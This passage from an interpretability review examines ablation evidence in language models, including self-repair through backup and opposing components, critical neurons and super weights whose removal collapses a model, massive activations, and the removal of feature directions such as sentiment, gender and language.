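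A backup that switches on only after a loss would contribute a constant amount as the signal weakened, then more once the signal fell below some level. To test the shape of the response, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each straight line to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict those at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the component's range. A slightly curved line predicted the same points better, so the test is stronger evidence that the response is gradual than that it is exactly straight.

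Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, each the fixed pattern that a unit, or part of an attention head or MLP layer, adds to the residual stream. Of these, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). They describe all 68 as following the law, but they judged this by the gain alone, and the line fitted some of the 68 poorly. The gains seem to reflect how the network is wired. Components whose incoming weights aligned more closely with the core's output had larger gains, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The weights did not predict whether a gain was positive or negative.

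The law also held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the negative head that suppresses names the model is about to repeat, had the largest gain, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. The other negative head, 11.10, did not follow the law, because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, head 11.10's response became almost linear, which suggests that it had been reacting to the core mainly through 10.7.

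Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from one task with two answers. They chose the 81 directions because the directions' weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other components. Beyond a dose of −1, where the core's activity leaves the range between the two statements, most responses levelled off and the law no longer held. They accept that some components might be inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

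### Backups and opponents

A backup and an opponent can produce the same self-repair. McGrath and colleagues illustrated the difference with two small models, and a variation on them shows how to tell the mechanisms apart. In both versions, the main part adds 1 to the margin. In the first, a backup adds 0.7 only when the main part is missing. In the second, the rest of the model always adds 0.7, and an opponent subtracts 0.7 only when the main part is present.

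| Removed | Margin with a backup | Margin with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Main part | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Backup or opponent | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Both | 0 | 0.7 |

Removing the main part causes a loss of 0.3 whether the other part is a backup or an opponent, although the main part's direct effect is 1. In both cases, the loss from removing the two parts together is 0.7 larger than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, so that comparison does not distinguish a backup from an opponent either. Removing the other part after the main part does distinguish them, because this causes further damage if the other part is a backup and has no effect if it is an opponent.

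By this test, GPT-2 Small has real backups, because removing the eight backup heads did over three times as much damage once the name movers were gone. The two negative heads behave more like opponents, so the name-completion circuit contains both mechanisms.

In the four larger models, a unit's own contribution can be used to answer the same question, because it is what remains when the core's signal is absent. The strongest counterweight in each model had a negative own contribution, so these four units are opponents, and their apparent repair is a reduction in opposition.

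A component can have a negative gain without opposing the right answer. One direction in a Mistral attention head, for example, contributes +0.22 in the intact model and +0.30 when the core's signal is absent, according to its fitted line. It supports the right answer in both cases, and slightly more without the core's signal, as a partial backup would. GPT-2 Small's backups behave similarly. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the loss from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.104 in almost equal steps. So Ahmad and colleagues are right that these heads do not switch on suddenly, but a gradual response is compatible with redundancy.

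Self-repair is evidence of redundancy only when it comes from a backup. In that case, ablating the main part understates how much it normally contributes. If the repair comes from a part that opposes the main one, the ablation correctly measures the main part's net effect in the intact model. The direct effect is then misleading because it leaves out the opposition that the main part triggers.

Self-repair through backup heads or opposing components is not evidence of distributed storage. A main head and its backup can each be a localized mechanism, and an opposing component need not store any of the information it counteracts.

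Both violate Farah's locality assumption, since the remaining parts change what they do, but that alone does not make a system integrated in the strict sense. If a component reliably follows *E* = own + gain × dose, we can still state its function, including how it depends on the core. It would be better to call the system integrated if the gain itself depended on many other components. There are hints of this in models with two core units, where slightly weakening both changed the counterweights by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone.

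*Accordion* (2026) found another pattern of interaction in a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the model's prediction error by a total of 24.65 units, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. If the layers were spare copies of each other, joint removal would normally do more harm than the separate removals combined. Neighbouring layers may instead depend on each other, so that removing one already makes much of the others' work useless. For three layers spaced four apart, the joint effect was 96 to 103% of the sum of the separate effects. *Accordion* concludes that the effects of neighbouring layers are not independent but does not identify the mechanism.

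### Opposition in undamaged models

If self-repair often consists of reduced opposition, intact models should contain plenty of opposition to reduce. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of individual units and attention channels to the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against the token totalled a median of seven times the net, which means 8 points in favour for every 7 against. Oskin attributes most of the opposing contributions to routine upkeep of the residual stream rather than to a rival answer. Anti-erasure also requires these contributions to respond to the particular components they cancel, and their size does not show that they do.

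Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's addition, the opposition from the next layer changed roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during pretraining. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones.

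Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a less purposeful explanation. In many recent models, each MLP unit multiplies the value it reads by a second number, its *gate*. A closed gate should block the value, but the functions most models use for gates go slightly below zero. If a closed gate is −0.2 and the unit reads 3, the unit outputs −0.6 instead of 0. Many units write in roughly the same direction they read from, so when their gates are closed they subtract a little of what is already in the residual stream.

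In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, this leak reduced what earlier layers had written by about the same amount whether or not it was relevant. An MLP layer opposed the previous layer's addition at the same token no more than it opposed that layer's addition at a different token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan then continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the leak, which is the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, but it ended at −0.170 in a copy with unchanged gates. The opposition between layers in this model therefore depends on the leak, and it is weak evidence that layers correct each other's errors.

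Leaking gates cannot explain self-repair in general. Self-repair occurs in GPT-2 Small, even though GPT-2 has no such gates and its neighbouring layers do not oppose each other on average. A leak that affects every direction equally would also not explain a few units with unusually large gains. But such a leak could explain some of the weak counterweights in the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, which all have gated MLPs. Where it does, thousands of units may take part in the apparent repair without storing anything about the answer.

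### Effects of the intervention itself

Ablations can put a network into states that no text would produce, and its behaviour in those states may be poor evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", which are units or circuits that are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour once an experimenter intervenes. A hidden pathway could restore the right answer after an ablation and look exactly like a backup. The model would then have some redundancy under ablation, but that would not show that it uses the pathway on real text.

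The dose scale shows how far an ablation can push a unit outside its natural range. In the example with activities of 8 and 2, setting the core unit to zero gives a dose of −1.67 on the true statement, which more than reverses its signal. On the false statement, zero is a dose of +1.67, so the same ablation strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not on every sentence. For name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 Small, the dose fell outside the natural range on 40% of sentence pairs. This may be one reason Rushing and Nanda found self-repair so irregular.

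Larger interventions also make it harder to assign an effect to one component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect measured by replacing a component's activity combines the component's own effect with its interactions with other components. These interactions grow as the replacement activity gets further from the original. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, the interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid others.

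But unnatural activity does not explain all the evidence. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines within the natural range of the core's activity, and the backup heads in GPT-2 Small copy names in ordinary text without any ablation.

Rescaling is also too weak to explain the counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues measured the rescaling in three of their models and calculated its effect on one prominent counterweight in each. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the response, and for no more than 0.6% within the natural range. In half the cases, it would have pushed the contribution the wrong way. At high doses of reversal, several counterweights also changed from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Rescaling cannot cause that change because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

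The 4.5% is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. Their study removed heads, which usually shortens the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with one from another statement, which may not shorten the stream. Rescaling may therefore still explain much of the self-repair in studies that delete components. To the extent that it does, the repair shows only that all components share a final step that adjusts to their combined size, and is not evidence of redundancy or distributed storage.

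### Repair without practice

Components that counteract other components partly resolve the puzzle that McGrath and colleagues raised. A model can compensate for ablation without being trained to if the response already does something useful on ordinary text, such as preventing repetition, or is a by-product of the gates.

Real backups need another explanation, and Rushing and Nanda favour the *iterative inference* hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running estimate of the next token, and many components each reduce the remaining error. If one head has already copied the right name, later heads that could copy it have less error to reduce. If that head is removed, more error remains when the stream reaches them.

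Part of this idea was tested by adding a head's output back into its own input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as if its work had already been done, but other heads contributed more. The hypothesis also does not fit heads whose work nothing else seems to replace, such as induction heads.

Fine-tuning can strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained a model further on the name-completion task and found that self-repair for name mover head 9.9 grew steadily before changing abruptly. We would expect this if self-repair comes from components that help with the task anyway, but results from a single head are weak evidence.

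Models can also learn to tolerate damaged input without practising on it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences, using only correct examples. The models could often still predict the next number after the experimenters deleted or replaced some earlier ones. Ablating half or even all of the heads in one layer hardly changed average accuracy on these damaged sequences, so the recovery did not depend on a particular set of heads in one layer. However, many of the remaining numbers in an arithmetic sequence reveal the same rule, so part of the redundancy is in the input rather than in the network.

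## Neurons and weights whose loss ruins a whole model

Careful pruning can remove many of a language model's weights without ruining it, and later components often compensate for a lost attention head. But removing three well-chosen units, or even one weight, leaves some models unable to write a sentence. These models have a critical point at which performance breaks down, whereas Rumelhart and McClelland wrote in 1986 that networks like theirs had none.

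### Three units in a 72-billion-parameter model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, October 2025) searched 21 language models for small sets of units whose loss would destroy the ability to use language. They ran each model once on a 30-token Wikipedia passage and 100 more times on the same passage with random noise added to the token vectors. They ranked the units by how much the noise changed their activity. They then set the activity of the top unit to zero, then the top two, and so on until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They call the units in this set *critical neurons*.

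For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to token *t* before seeing it.

Zeroing three units of Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10.23 to about 22,400. Zeroing three units of the much smaller Gemma-7B raised it from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. The study's abstract wrongly attributes the larger rise, given as "up to 20 orders of magnitude", to a 72-billion-parameter model. A model that gave every token in Gemma's vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity of only about 256,000, so the damaged Gemma was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

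The study's count of more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model would leave about 65 weights for each. Units in a model of this size have thousands of weights each, so the usual count would be in the millions. Three neurons are a tiny share of either total.

When Qin and colleagues asked for the capital of France, the damaged Qwen model produced garbled characters and a damaged Llama model produced a row of backslashes. Three damaged models with about 70 billion parameters each scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Some of these were multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score above zero. The models had therefore stopped giving recognisable answers, but they may still have stored the facts.

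The collapse was sudden. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has four critical neurons, Qin and colleagues tested every combination:

| Critical neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Any one of the four is enough to keep the model working, so each looks almost irrelevant when removed alone. As with the erasure-coded disks, redundancy delays the failure but makes it abrupt.

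Qwen2.5-32B is less fragile. Its perplexity rose more than tenfold, from 7.4 to 101, only after it lost 45 units, and the search found no set among its 1,000 top-ranked units whose loss raised perplexity a hundredfold.

Qin and colleagues also weakened the critical neurons instead of silencing them. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activity of all seven raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Cutting it to 30% raised perplexity to 2,194, and cutting it to zero raised perplexity to 3.9 million. But reversing the sign of the activity at full strength raised perplexity only to 26. Later layers therefore seem to depend mainly on the activity being large. If they relied on its sign for information about the text, reversing the sign should have done more harm than removing the activity.

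### Random damage to GPT-2

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared random and chosen damage in GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on several tasks. They treated the 9,216 outputs of its MLP layers as units. Using a method from brain imaging, they found ten groups of units whose activity tended to vary together. They then silenced either these groups, which made up less than 2% of the units, or a random 15%:

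| Task | Intact | Random 15% silenced | Chosen groups silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Sorting news articles by topic | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Judging whether a text answers a question | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |

Which units were silenced mattered much more than how many. Silencing one group of 36 lowered accuracy on news articles to 57.5%, while silencing another group of 72 left it at 84.7%.

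These tasks have only a few possible answers, and Wang and Bagci found that newer models tolerate much less random damage, so 15% is not a typical safe amount. But the contrast between random and chosen damage is easy to explain. If a network fails only when it loses three particular units, removing a random 15% of its units will remove all three about once in 300 attempts (0.15³ ≈ 0.003).

Averages over random lesions can also hide the few that do severe damage. Qin and colleagues silenced 1,000 random units in one part of Llama-3.2-1B's MLP layers and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity averaged 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Since the intact model's perplexity was about 18, a spread that wide suggests a minority of the lesions did most of the harm.

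### One weight in Llama-7B

A year earlier, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, had found that some models depend on a single weight. They called it a *super weight*, although it is not the largest weight in the model. They compared removing it from Llama-7B with removing the 7,000 largest other weights:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
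|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Guessing would score about 29% on these tasks, so the model without its super weight kept roughly a sixth of its original margin over guessing. It could hardly write. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

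The super weight sits in an early MLP layer and connects one of the layer's units to one *channel* (one number in the vector) of the residual stream. At a certain position in the text, that unit is unusually active. The super weight multiplies this activity, and the product far exceeds everything else the layer adds to the channel. The residual stream carries the huge value through the later layers at almost constant size, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight reduces the value by 75%.

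To measure how much of the harm came from losing this value, Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the value at the layer where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, which may be too high. Two of the seven scores after restoration match the intact model's to two decimal places, while the other five remain far lower, which looks like a copying error. Without those two tasks, the recovery is 31%. The rest of the harm presumably comes from losing the super weight's effect at other positions in the text, which the restoration did not repair.

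Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing one to six weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models, removing the two largest weights from the same kind of layer had no measurable effect, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Those five models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues find them by looking for spikes in activity, not by ranking weights.

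### Massive activations

Researchers call these huge values *massive activations*. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through several models. One or two early attention or MLP layers write them into the residual stream, most later layers leave them unchanged, and a few layers near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the MLP layer that writes them is the one where Yu and colleagues had found the super weight.

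Later layers are sensitive to massive activations partly because of normalization. Before each attention or MLP layer, the model divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its channels. Suppose a vector has 100 channels, of which 99 are +1 or −1 and one is 100. Normalization then gives:

| Change before normalization | Large channel | Other channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | ±0.1 |
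| 15 of the other channels removed | 9.96 | ±0.1 (those remaining) |
| Large channel halved | 9.81 | ±0.2 |
| Large channel reversed | −9.95 | ±0.1 |
| Large channel removed | 0 | ±1.0 |

While the large channel is present, changes to the other channels barely alter the vector that later layers receive, so damaging them does little harm. Removing the large channel makes all the others ten times as large. The critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B behaved somewhat like this, since halving or reversing their activity did far less harm than removing it. Qiu likewise proposes, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, that such outliers work with normalization to rescale everything else.

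It is less certain that critical neurons and massive activations are the same thing. Most critical neurons are in the part of the MLP layer that contains super weights, and the search for critical neurons ranks units by the absolute change in their activity, which favours units with large activity. But when Qin and colleagues ranked units directly by the size of their activity, silencing even the top 1,000 did not cause a comparable collapse. They also argue that critical neurons are not just units with unusually large activity, because the collapse was the same when they ran the models at higher numerical precision. That result rules out rounding errors as the cause, but a unit's activity can be very large without causing rounding errors.

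Massive activations appear at only a few tokens, often the first in the text, and affect other positions through attention. Each head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token contains information useful to that head. Many heads put most of their attention on one token with a massive activation, which researchers call an *attention sink*. Sun and colleagues found that the nearly constant vector produced by a massive activation helps heads do this, and they describe massive activations as "implicit parameters" of the model.

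Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B pointed in almost the same direction for every input, across different tasks, after the layer where the massive activation arises. They then weakened the activation's influence by masking some channels on the way into attention. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 64.4% to 64.9%, so the model does not need this influence at full strength.

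### Models without the weakness

Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the type of normalization, and the resulting models predicted text just as well. Attention sinks remained, so heads can form them without massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) suggests that massive activations help keep training stable by damping the error signals that build up at the first token. A modification called V-scale, which provides some of this damping by other means, largely suppressed massive activations. They therefore seem to be a by-product of common design choices. But a model without them could still depend on a few parts of some other kind, so it might not survive the worst possible lesion.

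*Mixture-of-experts* models replace an MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) looked for super weights in four such models. All four had spikes in activity, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel removed the suspected weights. Most of these models are trained to spread work evenly among their experts within each small batch of text, whereas Qwen3-MoE was trained to balance it over much larger batches, which lets experts specialise more. Wesel suggests that this explains the difference but did not train models to test it. The search could have missed critical weights in other parts of the three robust models.

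The critical part may also be larger than a single weight. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in many open mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen3-MoE, these are the three experts in which Wesel found the super weights.

### A condition that every answer needs

These results refute the claim that no single part of such a network is critical, but they do not refute distributed storage. A weight stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, which is far too few to record the answers to thousands of unrelated questions. Most of Llama-7B's information about science or grammar must therefore have been stored outside the super weight.

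A memory can be distributed and still fail when a single unit is lost, as a small change to the 1,000-input memory shows. Suppose one extra unit, whose activity is always 1, multiplies every input before it reaches the weights. Removing a random half of the weights still leaves the output wrong only about eight times in ten thousand, but removing the extra unit turns every input into zero, and the memory fails on all 51 patterns. The patterns are still spread across the weights as widely as before, and they can all be recalled again once the unit's activity returns to 1. Recall depends on the extra unit, but the unit stores none of the patterns. Likewise, the transistors whose loss stopped all three video games did not store the games.

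Yu and colleagues' restoration experiment supports this interpretation. The value they restored was practically the same for every prompt, so it could not have contained the answer to any particular question. Restoring it still recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy, which means the knowledge behind those answers must have survived elsewhere in the model.

When Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 9.59 to 42,024. They also tested it on science questions with four possible answers, which it chose between by comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. Its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so it kept almost three quarters of its lead over guessing. Other models fell to the level of guessing on the same test, and their scores cannot show whether the knowledge was gone or merely inaccessible.

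The choice of ablation also matters here. Qin and colleagues set activity to zero, and removing Llama-7B's super weight cut its massive activation to a quarter of the normal size. Resample ablation would replace a massive activation with its value from another text, which is almost identical, so it should do little harm. An experimenter could conclude that the activation was unimportant after using only resample ablation, or might think it stored the model's knowledge after using only zero ablation. Together, the two results would show that the model depends on the activation even though it carries almost no information about the text.

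## Removing a single feature direction

Losing a super weight harms almost everything a model can do. Researchers can cause much narrower losses by removing a direction, a fixed pattern across many units, while leaving every unit in place. For example, they can weaken a model's command of French while barely affecting its Japanese.

### Subtracting a pattern

Let *h* be the list of activities at some point in a network, and let *v* be a direction, a list of the same length whose squares add up to 1. The sum of their unit-by-unit products, *h*·*v*, measures how much of the pattern is present. *Directional ablation* subtracts that amount of the pattern:

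*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.

Afterwards, *h*′·*v* is zero for every input, and any pattern at right angles to *v* is unchanged. This is how the rose was removed from the rose and steak network.

Suppose *v* has equal weight on each of 1,000 units, so that every entry is about +0.03 or −0.03. If *h*·*v* is 3, the ablation removes the feature completely but changes each unit's activity by less than 0.1, which is small if typical activities are around 1. Silencing one unit with an activity of 1 would change *h*·*v* by only about 1%.

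Researchers find directions in several ways. They can average the activity over examples that share a property, such as reviews that are positive, and subtract the average over contrasting examples. They can train a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activities, and use its weights as the direction. Or they can train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activity vector from a few of them. The autoencoder's training uses no feature labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each direction responds to.

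Removing a direction at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write it back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removed a direction linked to derailed answers at all 80 layers of a model. Derailments fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction instead resulted in 19 and 23 derailments.

### Film reviews and biographies

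In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods on simple invented film reviews to look for a direction that separates positive from negative sentiment. In GPT-2 Small's first layer, the methods found roughly the same direction (the cosines between their results ranged from 0.73 to 0.99), and it was not concentrated in a few units.

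They then tested Pythia-2.8B on real film reviews. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62% and the logit margin by 71%. Removing random directions changed both by less than 1%. If guessing would score 50%, removing the sentiment direction eliminated about three quarters of the model's lead over guessing.

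The models also used information outside the sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues took the heads in GPT-2 Small that handle the invented reviews and replaced their activity at the adjective and verb with activity from a review of the opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's answer in 97% of cases, compared with 58.3% when they replaced only the part of the activity along the sentiment direction.

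These tests concern a single task, so they cannot show how specific the loss is. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measured two abilities at once. They trained a classifier on top of the small language model Pythia-70M to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by using gender alone. The researchers identified 67 features that influenced its answers, examined the texts that activated each one, and removed 55 that they judged irrelevant to profession. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

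| Classifier | Answers matching profession | Answers matching gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 units removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the removal, the classifier's answers matched gender little more often than chance (50%), and it became much better at recognising professions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment with another way of selecting features, which required removing fewer of them. The scores show that the classifier stopped relying on gender, but the model's activity may still have contained plenty of information about it.

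The row for units suggests that gender was harder to isolate in units than in directions, even though Marks and colleagues had used the balanced data to choose which units to remove. The comparison may understate how well units can isolate gender, because Marks and colleagues counted as units the numbers in the residual stream and in the outputs of MLP layers, where the weights have already mixed the activities of the units inside. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the units inside the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B. On a test of subject-verb agreement, this made the set of units needed about 100 times smaller. With a better method of scoring importance, about 200 units reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, comparable to the results with autoencoder features. These tests covered grammar in a larger model, so the results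 may not carry over to the biography experiment.

### Languages and names

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for features that are much more active in one language than in nine others. They removed the top two features for each language, one layer at a time, and measured how well three models predicted text. Predictions worsened much more in the target language than in the others.

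The features were not entirely specific to one language. In six layers of one model, the second French feature was also among the top two for Spanish, and removing the French features harmed Spanish in those layers too. Removing both French features together sometimes harmed French more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so one may partly compensate when the other is removed.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) used a stricter method that discards features which also respond to random strings of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language, and removing a language's top two features in a layer harmed only that language. The exception was English, where the same procedure had almost no effect in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts and spreads it over many features, but their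 method may instead miss the important English features.

Removing a feature can also have a specific effect that is too small to change behaviour. In the name-completion task, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found features in GPT-2 that each favour a particular name. Removing one lowered the logit margin by 0.67 on average when its name was the right answer, and hardly affected other sentences. The model still completed 98% of sentences correctly with fifteen of these features removed. This may be partly because the features came from layer 9, and heads in later layers can copy the name from the sentence again.

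### Side effects

Removing a direction can do more than remove the feature it is named after. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) damaged models so that their answers resembled disordered language, including aphasia, and identified a direction associated with each lesion. If a lesion worked by adding its direction, removing the direction should restore normal language. Removal stopped the damaged models from producing the disorder but left their answers scrambled. It also changed the intact models' answers in all 54 cases. In a further test, removing random directions undid the lesions in 21 of 27 attempts. The study concluded that the original removals were no evidence that the lesions acted through those directions.

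Removing random directions, which did no harm in the sentiment experiment, is also a weaker control than it appears. The residual stream of Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 channels, so removing a random direction takes away, on average, only 1/2,560 of the squared length of the activity vector. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction along which the activity varies as much as it does along the sentiment direction. Measuring other abilities, as in the language experiments, is even more informative.

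### Concepts that survive the first removal

Sometimes a concept can still be read after its direction is removed. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) studied GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single vector. They trained a linear classifier to separate words associated with men from words associated with women, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process on what remained. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

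The number of rounds depends on the method as well as on the vectors, so needing many rounds is not by itself strong evidence that gender is widely distributed. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the words by their position along one direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Each word's label therefore depended on a single number, however many rounds it took to hide the labels.

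An example adapted from Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, shows how this can happen. Let *S* be a number whose sign is the concept, and let *N* be an unrelated number. Both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. One unit's activity is *S* + *N* and the other's is *N*. A classifier can recover *S* perfectly by subtracting the second unit from the first, but removing the direction it uses does not remove all trace of *S*:

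| Change | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Best accuracy in guessing the sign of *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *S* + *N* | *N* | 100% |
| Classifier's direction removed | *N* + *S*/2 | *N* + *S*/2 | 65% |
| Difference between class averages removed | 0 | *N* | 50% |
| Unit 1 overwritten with unit 2 | *N* | *N* | 50% |

Hiding the concept takes two rounds if each round removes the classifier's direction, but only one if it removes the difference between the class averages. The second round with the classifier's direction also destroys *N*. If the two units had been *S* and *N* from the start, one round with the classifier's direction would have been enough, even though the units would have contained exactly the same information. Jin and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds does not measure how many directions a concept has.

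Another weakness of Ravfogel and colleagues' type of classifier is that it places its boundary according to the nearest examples, as *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) points out, so the direction it finds may do little to separate the rest. *LEACE* (2023) confirms that, for any concept with two values, removing the difference between the class averages is enough to prevent every linear classifier from detecting the concept, though a nonlinear classifier may still detect it.

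The last row of the table shows another way to hide the concept, which leaves *N* in both units. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that many different operations can hide the same concept from linear classifiers. These operations can have different side effects. For example, a later component that reads *N* from the first unit would fail after the third row's change but not after the fourth's.

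Even with better methods, a concept does not always reduce to one direction. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative accounts of 221 events, each in four tones and for four audiences. In three models, the average difference between the representations of positive and negative accounts pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience. But that direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared difference between an individual positive account and its negative counterpart.

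Much of the rest probably reflects the different words in the two texts. Some of it varied consistently with tone and audience. Adding the tone-related part to Llama's activity changed the tone of its output while preserving the sentiment in 98.7% of cases. So the remainder seems to concern how the model expresses sentiment more than whether the sentiment is positive. Whether this counts as part of the concept of sentiment depends partly on how the concept is defined.

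### Local or distributed relative to what?

The sharp loss of a feature is compatible with distributed storage, because some distributed memories behave the same way. If we remove the direction of one stored pattern from the input of the 1,000-input memory, the memory no longer responds to that pattern. Any other stored pattern typically has an overlap of about 0.03 with the removed one, so its signal falls by only about 0.03², or 0.1%. We could erase any of the 51 items in this way. The memory is therefore almost perfectly localized in terms of directions, even though it is completely distributed across weights and units.

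The residual stream vector can also be rotated, provided that we rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match. In a model that normalizes the stream only by its length, the rotated copy gives the same output for every text. We can choose the rotation so that the sentiment direction becomes a single channel. An experimenter who silenced one channel at a time would then find that sentiment was localized in the copy and distributed in the original, so whether sentiment is local or distributed depends on what we count as the parts.

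Some ways of dividing a network into parts are better than others. This matters because localization would be too easy if a researcher could define a part to match any result. Arora and colleagues point out that an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each of its units separately, so rotating their activities would change what the layer computes. This makes the units a more natural choice of parts than the channels of the residual stream. The right choice also depends on the question. Someone who wants to remove one ability and keep the others may need directions, but an engineer who wants to know whether a chip will keep working has little use for them, because hardware faults damage weights and units.

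Removing a single unit and removing a feature direction can both be informative about the same network. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a language model trained so that many of its units perform simple logical operations. The model used the features that its readable units tracked, but the individual units were redundant. An experimenter who removed only single units would have missed the features' importance.

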